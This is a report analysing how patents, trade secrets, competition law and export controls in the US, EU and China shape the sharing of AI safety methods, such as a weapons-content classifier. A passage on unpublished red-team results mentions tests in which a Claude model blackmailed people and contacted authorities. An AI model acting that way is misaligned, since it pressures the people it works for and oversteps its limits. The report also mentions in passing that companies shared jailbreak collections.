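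Larger companies own many more AI patents. In WIPO's ranking for generative AI, the Chinese companies Tencent, Ping An and Baidu take the first three places, IBM comes fifth, Google's parent Alphabet eighth and Microsoft tenth. These counts do not separate safety methods from other inventions, and titles are a poor guide, since a patent on "content classification" might cover a filter for weapons-related content or a tool for sorting customer complaints. A patent's claims define what it covers, but nobody has published a review of the claims across all these companies. One of the companies may well own a patent that a developer of safety tools would infringe without knowing it.

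### OpenAI's promise not to sue

A company can choose not to enforce its patents. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), a two-paragraph statement, OpenAI pledges to use its patents only defensively. The pledge doesn't mention any country, so a Brazilian developer with American customers could in principle rely on it as much as an American one. It lapses for anyone who makes or threatens a claim against OpenAI, helps someone else do so, or engages "in activities that harm us or our users".

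That last exception drew most of the criticism when the wording first appeared in 2024. Lawyers at the American patent firm MBHB pointed out in *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) that competing with OpenAI harms it and that criticising it might too. They added that a statement on a website is not a contract, that OpenAI can withdraw it at any time, and that it would probably not bind a company that bought the patents.

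American courts can refuse to enforce a patent if the owner misled someone into believing it would not sue and that person relied on the belief, so the lawyers go a little too far when they conclude that the pledge would give an accused company no defence. But a developer would find it hard to show that it reasonably relied on a promise with so wide an exception. A company selling a rival safety classifier would be especially exposed because it takes business from OpenAI.

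OpenAI has granted firmer patent rights for one safety tool. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models that classify messages according to whatever policy a developer writes. They are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which includes an explicit worldwide licence to any OpenAI patents that the models would otherwise infringe. A user loses this patent licence only by filing a lawsuit claiming that the same software infringes a patent. The licence protects a developer in Jakarta who uses or adapts the models, but not one who writes a similar classifier from scratch.

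### The Shared AI License Foundation

In April 2026 Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the biotechnology company Genentech founded the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), whose members license certain AI patents to one another. eBay, TD Bank Group, Block and Figma also joined. According to CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), the licence is worldwide and royalty-free, and members cannot transfer it or extend it to anyone else. Membership costs $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies.

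The licence covers foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots) and the software that supports them, including training software. Scherer (2026) writes in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* that it excludes hardware, user applications, user interfaces and field-specific versions of a model. A patented way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests would probably be covered. The weapons classifier is harder to place because it supports a foundation model but could also be called an application for a specific field, and the members might disagree about which it is.

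Press coverage has overstated the size of the collection. Scherer writes that the members hold more than 33,000 patents on foundational AI, but ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* (2026) gives 33,000 as the number of patents they have filed or acquired since 2019, without saying that all of them concern AI. Scherer's percentages imply a much smaller total. About 41.2% of Anthropic's portfolio would qualify for the licence, and that share makes up 0.3% of everything that qualifies. If Anthropic owns 17 patent families, as PatentVest estimates, seven would qualify and the total would be between 2,000 and 2,800 families, about 60% of them IBM's and 32% Microsoft's.

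Several of the most important developers, including OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI, had not joined SAIL when it launched. At the end of May, Scherer (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* that SAIL was still looking for members. SAIL gives non-members no rights and does not protect members against non-members' patents, including those held by firms that make no products and earn their money by suing companies that do.

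All nine companies at the launch were North American. Linda Biel, who manages SAIL, told Scherer that it had not ruled out Chinese members but did not want to admit companies with a history of disregarding intellectual property. SAIL's rules also exclude anyone on certain US government restricted-party lists, which would keep out some Chinese companies even if its managers wanted to admit them. The fee is likely to matter more than the rules to a small developer in Nairobi, because the developer would be paying for protection from lawsuits mostly in countries where it has no customers.

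### Whether a patent has stopped a safety method

No patent is publicly known to have stopped a developer from using an AI safety method. Lumenci found no lawsuits over any of Anthropic's patents as of September 2025. RLHF, the safety method that spread furthest, did so after its inventors published it. The clearest legal obstacle to using a particular tool is Meta's apparent exclusion of EU companies from Llama Guard 4. That exclusion comes from Meta's terms of use for the model, so it would apply even if Meta owned no patents.

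This record is weaker evidence than it seems. A company that drops a method after a warning from its lawyers has no reason to announce it, and most patent disputes end in private settlements. The patents are also new. OpenAI's earliest applications date from 2022, and companies seldom sue over a technology until it is lucrative. Still, if patents were a major reason that developers outside the United States use fewer safety methods, at least a few of them would probably have complained by now.

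European regulation could change this. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards to support the EU's AI Act, and CMS notes that their rules on intellectual property could lead to standard-essential patents, which cover technology that anyone following the standard has to use. If a standard called for a patented way of testing or monitoring a model, a developer in Munich could no longer choose a different method and would probably have to pay for a licence. A developer in São Paulo would face the same cost only if it wanted to sell in Europe.

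## Trade secrets and unpublished know-how

Much of what makes a safety method work never appears in a published patent. The developer in São Paulo could build the weapons classifier from Anthropic's papers without needing a patent licence, but would still lack the training data, the threshold settings and the record of what went wrong during development. Companies that hoped to make Covid-19 vaccines faced a similar problem, since nobody can learn to run a vaccine factory from a patent alone.

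### How a trade secret differs from a patent

Article 39 of TRIPS requires WTO members to protect "undisclosed information", the treaty's term for trade secrets. According to the WTO's text, information qualifies if

- it is secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it
- it has commercial value because it is secret
- its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret

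The holder can then stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing the information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". According to a footnote, this includes breaking a contract, breaking a confidence and persuading someone else to do either. It also covers a company that gets the secret second-hand, if the company knew about the dishonesty or was grossly negligent in not knowing.

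| | Patent | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|
| How protection starts | An office grants it for a particular country or region | It applies without any filing, once the three conditions hold |
| Disclosure | The applicant must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out | None |
| Duration | Generally 20 years from filing | No fixed term |
| Effect of publication | Publication is part of the process | Protection ends |
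| Someone who makes the same discovery independently | Needs a licence | May use it, and may publish it |

Anthropic would not need a Brazilian patent to bring a claim if a former employee gave its threshold settings to the São Paulo developer, because Brazilian law protects trade secrets without registration. But Anthropic would have no claim if the developer found equally good settings through its own experiments.

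Experimenting on Anthropic's own product is riskier. American and European law generally allow reverse engineering, working out how a product functions by examining it. The developer could send thousands of requests to Anthropic's chatbot and note which ones trigger the classifier. But if the chatbot's terms of use forbid this, Anthropic could argue that the developer broke a contract to get the information.

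A company can combine patents with trade secrets. It could, for example, patent the design of a classifier and keep its best settings secret. IPPT's *Trade Secrets* describes the inventor of a manufacturing method as choosing between patenting it, which means explaining how it works, and keeping it secret. But TRIPS does not oblige countries to make applicants reveal the best way of carrying out an invention. American law requires applicants to reveal it, although since 2011 nobody has been able to get a patent cancelled because the applicant left it out.

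### Why safety work stays unpublished

Companies have a good commercial reason to hide failed attempts. A list of training runs that made a classifier refuse too many harmless questions could save a competitor months of work, though it would be of little use to a terrorist. American law can protect such a list as a trade secret, because knowing what does not work is also valuable. Often, though, nobody decides to withhold anything. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that a company may just not want the process of writing a paper.

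Monitoring thresholds are secret mainly because publishing them would be dangerous. Someone who knew the score at which the classifier stops an answer could keep rewording a request until the answer scored just below it. Much of the training data is sensitive for the same reason, since it includes questions and answers about weapons. Government secrecy rules protect the NNSA's nuclear indicators, which may not count as trade secrets because their value lies in security rather than commerce.

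A company's reasons for hiding red-team results, the findings of people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses, can change over time. While a flaw remains open, a detailed report shows others how to exploit it. Publication is safer once the company has fixed the flaw, but its lawyers may still object because a record of what the company knew could help someone who sues it. Publishing can also bring bad press. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in tests, its Claude model had blackmailed people and contacted the authorities, and many news articles criticised Claude. A competitor that had found the same behaviour and kept quiet would have avoided the criticism.

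These reasons need different remedies. A company might sell its commercial secrets for the right price, but it should release dangerous information only to people it trusts, regardless of price. If it fears a lawsuit, it may need a change in the law or a promise from the authorities before it will share anything.

### Whether developers hold back research they could share

Some researchers suspect that AI companies withhold safety research that others could use, although the companies do publish a good deal. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about better ways of using human feedback and 19 were about interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. Only ten were about making models robust against unusual or hostile inputs, and none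 were about controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

Human-feedback training was the largest category of papers, which is hard to reconcile with the simple suspicion that companies hide safety research to protect their commercial lead. This training makes chatbots more useful, so a company with that motive would have hidden it first. The small number of papers on robustness could reflect companies' fear of helping attackers or a lack of interest in the subject. As Delaney and colleagues acknowledge, a count of papers can't show how much research the companies withheld.

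Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher there said that publishing had become harder, especially for papers that raised a problem without offering a solution. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less safe than rival models.

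Other accounts are more favourable. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said the company's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very advanced AI and has since closed, had mostly been free to publish. A senior researcher at Anthropic said the same of colleagues there, but added that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the time it takes to write. Most of these people spoke anonymously, and none could measure how much work went unpublished across the industry.

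The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that member companies had given one another "enhanced safety protocols" and collections of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The companies therefore had useful safety information that they had not published but could share with competitors. This does not show that they should have published everything, because the forum also says that some of the resources it is developing are too sensitive for public release.

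The evidence supports the claim that companies leave a lot of safety research unpublished, but the evidence that they do so mainly for profit is much weaker. A commercial motive is plausible and has a parallel in another industry. Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that makers of self-driving cars guard their crash data partly because they see safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

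Unpublished findings do sometimes spread outside the company. The same former member of OpenAI's technical staff said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". Informal sharing helps companies whose engineers live in the same city and know each other socially, but it probably does little for a developer in Hangzhou or Nairobi. Withholding a paper may therefore delay a foreign developer much longer than a local rival.

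### What competition law allows rivals to share

Even companies that want to share may worry about competition (antitrust) law. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason they do not collaborate more.

The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". According to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An exchange of notes on blocking jailbreaks would probably fall under the rule of reason. An agreement to postpone new models is much riskier, because a court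 could see it as a restriction on output.

A company's lawyers may advise against even a low-risk exchange, since a successful private plaintiff can usually collect three times its losses. They also have less official guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* notes that the agencies began asking for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not published a draft. By August they had not issued guidance on AI security risks.

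Most legal analysts think that companies can already share a lot. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models. Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models to avoid attention from regulators, though neither company has confirmed this. Felstead also points to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge qualifying joint research projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The Act does not cover agreements to restrict output. Just Security objects that formal contracts and notifications are too slow for this kind of work. This objection is convincing for an urgent warning about a new jailbreak, but less so for a year-long project to build a shared safety test.

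Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of unnamed experts about agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a special antitrust exemption, although many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. If existing law can handle slowdowns, as several experts believed, it should also handle the exchange of test results.

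Fear of the law has nevertheless affected discussion of at least one topic, distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, testified in 2026 that members had been cautious about discussing even how to detect it and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Members seem to have made some progress on detection, since Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the forum, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from looser rules, and Just Security's article comes from supporters of a bill to loosen them.

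That bill, introduced in the U.S. Senate as the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies exchange information and assistance on specified dangers, including weapons development and the loss of human control over AI. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security purposes. The exemption for sharing would not cover price-fixing or exchanges of price and cost information. Companies could also agree to delay a model if they notified the Justice Department first.

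Most opposition to an antitrust exemption concerns such delays. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to "pace the frontier". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A separate bill on information sharing would avoid much of this criticism.

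An American exemption would only partly help a developer in another country. If Anthropic shared unpublished safety work with Mistral, both companies would still have to comply with European competition law. Special EU rules favour some joint research, but Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that the EU's top antitrust enforcer would be reluctant to see rivals compete less for the sake of safety. Sharing with DeepSeek would be harder still, because the Senate bill is partly intended to stop Chinese companies from obtaining American AI.

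### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Six companies already share some safety information under a voluntary agreement that they signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks and corrupted training data
- attempts to break into or manipulate models, including information about who might be behind them
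- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are American. The forum's *Membership* doesn't list nationality as a criterion, but a member must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models (the most advanced ones) at scale. That would rule out the start-ups in Nairobi and Jakarta. Information can still cross a border inside a member company, so Google DeepMind's staff in London could learn of a new jailbreak that Mistral's staff in Paris would have to discover for themselves.

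The agreement mostly covers problems, not the methods for solving them. A member that learns of a jailbreak still has to work out how to block it. In practice, the forum's members have gone somewhat further, exchanging safety protocols and developing guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could have both harmless and dangerous uses. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) observed that very few details of how the sharing worked were public. The forum's 2026 update says that the information supported members' safety work but gives no example that outsiders could check.

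The forum also planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. A Chinese or French developer might qualify on technical grounds, though the forum named no candidates.

### Lawsuits over secrets used abroad

Someone who takes a trade secret to another country may still be sued in an American court. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a secret sue in federal court. A related provision extends the law to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if "an act in furtherance of the offense" took place in the United States.

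US trade secret law can apply to conduct abroad. The Chinese company Hytera, which makes two-way radios, hired engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who brought thousands of confidential files with them, including source code. In 2024 a US appeals court held that the law covered Hytera's foreign conduct because Hytera had promoted the resulting radios at American trade shows. Motorola could therefore claim profits from Hytera's sales around the world.

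Suppose the São Paulo developer hired a former Anthropic engineer who brought the classifier's private training data, then advertised the finished product at a conference in San Francisco. Anthropic could ask an American court for the developer's profits from Brazilian customers too, although a US patent would normally give it no claim to those sales. Collecting the money would be difficult if the developer had no assets in the United States. The engineer could still use general skills learned at Anthropic, but it is often hard to distinguish those skills from trade secrets, and a cautious company might not hire the engineer at all.

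American law can also block imports made with stolen trade secrets. In 2011 an appeals court upheld a ban on railway wheels from a Chinese manufacturer, even though the theft had taken place in China. But the same court ruled in 2015 that the agency that issues such bans can block only physical goods, so it could not stop anyone from sending a classifier's weights to the United States over the internet.

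### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements limit a government's power to make foreign companies reveal how their software works. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 bars each government from requiring "the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software" as a condition of selling or using that software in its territory. The ban protects software owned by people and companies from the other two countries. The ban also covers "an algorithm expressed in that source code", by which the agreement means a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result.

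Mexico therefore could not make Anthropic give its classifier's code to Mexican developers as a condition of selling Claude there. Regulators and courts may still demand the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. If a chatbot had helped someone plan an attack, a Mexican regulator could examine the code but could not pass it on to local companies. It is less clear whether a government could inspect every chatbot's code before allowing the chatbot on the market, because a routine check may not count as "specific".

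Other trade agreements protect source code differently. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Vietnam and Britain, protects only mass-market software and does not mention algorithms. It excludes software used for critical infrastructure and lets governments require changes to source code to make a program comply with the law. The trade agreement between Britain and the EU has exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators enforcing laws on public safety online.

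The United States has since become less enthusiastic about these clauses. In 2023 it withdrew its support for one in the WTO's e-commerce negotiations, saying governments needed room to regulate technology companies. The text that negotiators published in 2024 did not include such a clause.

These clauses probably do little to stop safety methods from spreading. They bind only governments, so a company may share its code with anyone, subject to other laws. They also protect source code, but the most valuable parts of the weapons classifier are its training data, weights and settings. A government could argue that none of these is source code, and it might then be free to demand them under its own compelled-disclosure law. It would still get only what the company had recorded, not the experience of the engineers who built the classifier.

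## Export controls on AI knowledge, software and models

Export controls can stop a company from sharing something it wants to share, whereas source-code clauses limit what a government can make it hand over. Governments designed export controls mainly for goods such as machine tools, chemicals and missile parts, and most safety methods fall outside them. The exceptions include work that deals directly with weapons and cyberattacks, which is some of the most useful safety work.

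### How a control applies to software and knowledge

Most export controls start from a list of restricted items. The United States, most EU members and other countries agree on common entries through a group called the Wassenaar Arrangement, then write them into their own laws. The US list is the Commerce Control List, part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. The EU list is an annex to Regulation 2021/821.

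A typical entry describes an item by its performance, such as a machine tool that cuts more precisely than a stated tolerance. Related entries cover software and "technology" for that item. Technology means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, including advice and training as well as documents. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, concludes that AI algorithms, training data and models could all be covered as software or technology.

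Software is usually controlled if its maker "specially designed or modified" it for a listed item. The test for technology is whether it is "required", which the US regulations define as "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance. Their example is a product that is controlled only if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. If a factory using three production techniques can make the product run at only 399 megahertz, none of the three is required. If adding two more techniques raises the speed to 400, only those two need a licence.

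By this standard, SIPRI expects most basic machine-learning algorithms to remain uncontrolled because they have many uses. Training data is more likely to be controlled, since people select and label it for a purpose. A general recipe for training an image classifier would probably not need a licence even if an arms company used it, but a labelled set of radar images of one type of warship might. National authorities interpret both tests differently, so the same dataset could need a licence in one country but not in another.

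Under "catch-all" rules, an item that isn't on the list can still need a licence because of its use or its recipient. These rules cover unlisted software and technology intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. The United States also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that generally cannot receive even unlisted American items without a licence. BIS added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025. From then on, an American company needed a licence to send Z.ai the private code of a safety classifier, although no entry on the Commerce Control List describes such code.

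The US regulations do not apply to published technology or software, meaning unclassified material that is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Sending a manuscript to a foreign co-author or reviewer also counts as publishing if the author intends the work to become public. EU law also exempts information in the public domain and the minimum information required for a patent application.

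The two systems differ more on research. The EU exempts "basic scientific research", which excludes work aimed mainly at a practical goal. The American exemption for "fundamental research" includes engineering if the researchers intend to publish and have not accepted commercial or security restrictions on publication. A university team improving a weapons classifier could probably rely on the American exemption but not the European one. Anthropic couldn't rely on either for the details it withholds from its papers. The exemptions therefore help least with the know-how that foreign developers lack, and most with published ideas, which already cross borders easily.

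### When teaching an employee counts as an export

American controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export to that person's country.

Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco hires a Brazilian engineer on a temporary work visa and wants to teach the engineer its unpublished method for setting the threshold of its weapons classifier. The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or refugees, but it does apply to this engineer. Explaining the method aloud or letting the engineer read the source code counts as a release. Letting the engineer run the finished program does not, provided that this reveals neither the source code nor the technology behind the program.

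The laboratory then has to check whether it would need a licence to send the same knowledge to Brazil. It probably would not, because threshold settings do not match any entry on the list, so the lesson can go ahead. If someone has held several nationalities, the most recent citizenship or permanent residence counts, so the laboratory would treat an engineer who was born in Iran and later became Canadian as a Canadian.

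An employer could need an export licence if a job involved judging whether a chatbot's answers about a toxin were accurate. Unpublished details of how to produce certain toxins are controlled technology, and explaining them to engineers of some nationalities would require a licence. Employers have to consider this early because the petition for several common skilled-worker visas requires them to certify whether the job involves technology that needs one.

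EU law has no general equivalent. A company in Munich can teach the same engineer in its own office without exporting anything. Emailing the notes to São Paulo, however, would be an export. The EU does restrict some technical help to visitors from other countries when the help concerns listed items and weapons of mass destruction.

Because of this difference, a new list entry would have wider effects in the United States. If BIS listed a technique for training models, American laboratories might have to keep it from some of their own researchers. A European laboratory would mainly have to control what it sent abroad.

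### The weapons classifier under the US rules

The US rules mostly do not restrict the ordinary parts of the weapons classifier. The table covers recipients that are commercial developers in countries without a US embargo, are not on the Entity List and have no connection to weapons work.

| Form | Does sharing it abroad need a US licence? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Published idea | No | The rules do not cover published information |
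| Code | No if released; usually no if private | No list entry describes a content classifier |
| Trained classifier | Usually no | No list entry describes its weights |
| Training data | Possibly | It may contain unpublished information about weapons |
| Know-how | Usually no for settings; possibly for expert knowledge of weapons | The subject of the lesson matters |
| Model access | Unclear | A query transfers no copy of the model, but the answers may contain controlled technology |

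Training data is the hardest practical problem because it includes sample answers on forbidden subjects. A company could freely share samples that repeat a chemistry textbook, but it might not be able to share an accurate, unpublished account of making a controlled toxin. It would struggle to check every sample against the export control list, so a cautious lawyer might advise it not to export any of the dataset.

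The nuclear classifier's indicators also involve secrecy rules and the Department of Energy's controls on unclassified help to foreign nuclear programmes. A Commerce Department licence alone might therefore not be enough to send the indicators to South Korea.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security has advised that letting a customer use software on a company's own servers is generally not an export of the software, which favours foreign testers who use a model this way. But a tester who also gets the safeguard's design documents is receiving technology as well as using software. Companies also cannot safely assume that the government will never restrict access to a model, because in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models.

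Some other safety tools are closer than the weapons classifier to what export controls cover. American and European controls apply to certain software and technology for breaking into computers, which could include parts of a test of a model's hacking ability.

### The US rule on model weights

The US government briefly had a general rule on exporting the weights of advanced models. The Biden administration announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, as part of an "AI diffusion" rule that dealt mainly with chips. Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) described the rule as a break with traditional practice because it required licenses worldwide, not only for particular countries.

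The controls on model weights applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. They exempted any model whose weights the public could download, and any closed model weaker than the best downloadable one. Companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries could use an exemption from the licence requirement. The partners did not include Brazil, India, Kenya or some EU members, such as Poland.

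The rule would not have stopped a weapons classifier. Engineers estimate the computing used to train a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a classifier with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads) would take about 6 × (12 × 10^9) × 10^13, or 7 × 10^23, operations, which is less than 1% of the threshold.

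However, the rule could have restricted foreign safety researchers who needed a copy of a leading closed model. A chat window isn't enough for some research on a model's internal activity, or for installing the newer version of Anthropic's classifier, which reads that activity. The rule would have allowed exports of the classifier but not of the chatbot it was built for.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of the rule's requirements, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The Trump administration argued that the rule would hold back American innovation and damage relations with countries it had treated as second-tier partners. On the same day, BIS warned companies that helping to train AI models for weapons or military intelligence in China could still fall under the catch-all rules.

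By late 2026, individual orders such as the one to Anthropic were more visible in US policy on models than any general threshold. Officials can aim an order at a particular danger without restricting every large model. But a company in São Paulo has little way of predicting an order, unlike the 2025 rule, which it could have checked before choosing an American supplier.

### China's three tiers

China regulates technology exports more broadly than the United States does. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* explains that the country's regulations divide technology into three tiers:

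- prohibited technology, which nobody may export
- restricted technology, which needs approval from the Ministry of Commerce
- free technology, which a company may export but must register with the ministry after signing the contract

These regulations cover the transfer or licensing of patents, technical secrets and technical services out of mainland China through trade, investment or cooperation. A Chinese company that licensed an unlisted content filter to a start-up in Jakarta would therefore need to register the contract, while an American company would normally have nothing to file. Exporting restricted technology without approval can bring a fine of up to five times the illegal income, and sometimes criminal charges.

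The ministry first added AI to the restricted tier in August 2020, three weeks after President Trump ordered a ban on dealings with TikTok's Chinese owner. The new entries covered AI "interactive interface" technology and systems that recommend content according to a user's tastes. The entry on recommendations probably doesn't cover human-feedback training, which also learns from preferences but usually predicts what people in general will prefer.

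For several years after that, the catalogue shrank or changed little. In December 2023 the government cut it from 164 items to 134, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023). The July 2025 revision added one technology, for making battery materials, and removed three, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025).

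### The draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed a much larger expansion. The draft, announced jointly by the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry, would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI and 17 in medicine and solar power. It would prohibit exports of 14 of them and restrict exports of the other 26.

Officials and the press have described many of the AI entries, and none of them is about alignment or screening harmful content. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited tier would include large models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government functions. The restricted tier would include voiceprint recognition and "AI information processing", a phrase that could cover a content filter if officials read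 it broadly.

The cybersecurity entries are closer to safety work. Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a report for the state news agency, lists AI that generates and mutates malicious code as prohibited from export and AI that helps find software vulnerabilities as restricted. Vulnerability-finding tools are used both to repair systems and to break into them. A Chinese laboratory could need approval to license such a tool even to a foreign company that only wanted to fix its own software.

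Press reports also mention size thresholds. The announcement itself contains none and leaves the technical details to an annex, though a ministry spokesperson quoted in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) confirmed that most entries have specific technical criteria. Rong's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in a Chinese magazine, gives the figures. It reports that the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

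- its training took at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the abandoned US rule
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world

If Rong is right, these conditions could affect safety methods indirectly. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, for example, is a closed model with more than 2 trillion weights. Baidu's unpublished method for training it to refuse dangerous requests might count as part of the model's core technology and so need approval, but officials could also decide that "core technology" means only what makes a model powerful. Under either reading, the same refusal training on a small model would need no approval unless another entry covered it.

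The draft excludes technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Rong says ranks in the global top ten, so the new rules would have little effect on it. Releasing restricted technology for the first time would still need a licence, which the government would grant automatically. Xie and Huang report that automatic licences would also be available for joint research using foreign resources and for work on international standards. Both are common ways of sharing safety methods, and the paperwork should delay them only slightly if officials issue the licences as quickly as they promise.

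The controls on models would not cover remote services. Without anyone applying for a licence, a bank in Jakarta could use a restricted Chinese model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which would let the bank's software use the model. The developer would need permission to give the bank a copy to run on its own servers. A Chinese company that installed the model on its own cloud servers abroad could qualify for an automatic licence. In both China and the United States, foreign users can therefore get access to a model more easily than a copy of it, but access alone does not let foreign developers study or rebuild the model's safeguards.

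Remote access to AI models may not stay exempt from export controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

One part of the plan, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any technology listed in the draft, including under deals already in progress. They must register when they transfer ownership of the technology, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. They must name the recipient and destination, describe the intended use and estimate the value of the deal.

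Rong connects the new rules to Manus, an AI agent company that developed its product in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December, but Chinese authorities blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was off. Without such controls, a company could export its technology by moving abroad and then selling itself, even if it never sold or licensed the technology.

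The registration requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November, and in early November China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. A spokesperson quoted in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) said that "the vast majority" of AI technologies would remain freely exportable. That is plausible for safety methods, given what officials have said about the entries, but it will depend on the catalogue's final wording.

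### Whether export controls make AI safer

Supporters of strict controls argue that if only a few countries can build the most advanced models, their developers will feel less pressure to skip safety tests. They also argue that keeping weights and data centres in trusted countries makes theft harder. Winter-Levy (2024) describes this view in *The AI Export Dilemma*, drawing on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and researchers. As an example of the risk of theft, Winter-Levy cites Saudi agents who infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and stole sensitive information.

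Some evidence suggests that controls can preserve a lead. AsiaOne reports that restrictions on chips have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Chinese companies, though the gap is narrowing. It is harder to show that the leading companies use the extra time for safety. The wide differences between American companies' safety practices suggest that some do not use it that way.

This argument is also about chips and powerful models, and it doesn't apply well to safety methods. Denying a foreign developer advanced chips may prevent it from building a dangerous model, whereas denying it a weapons classifier leaves its model with one less safeguard. The case for controlling a safety method is much stronger if the method contains weapons information or would substantially help a rival.

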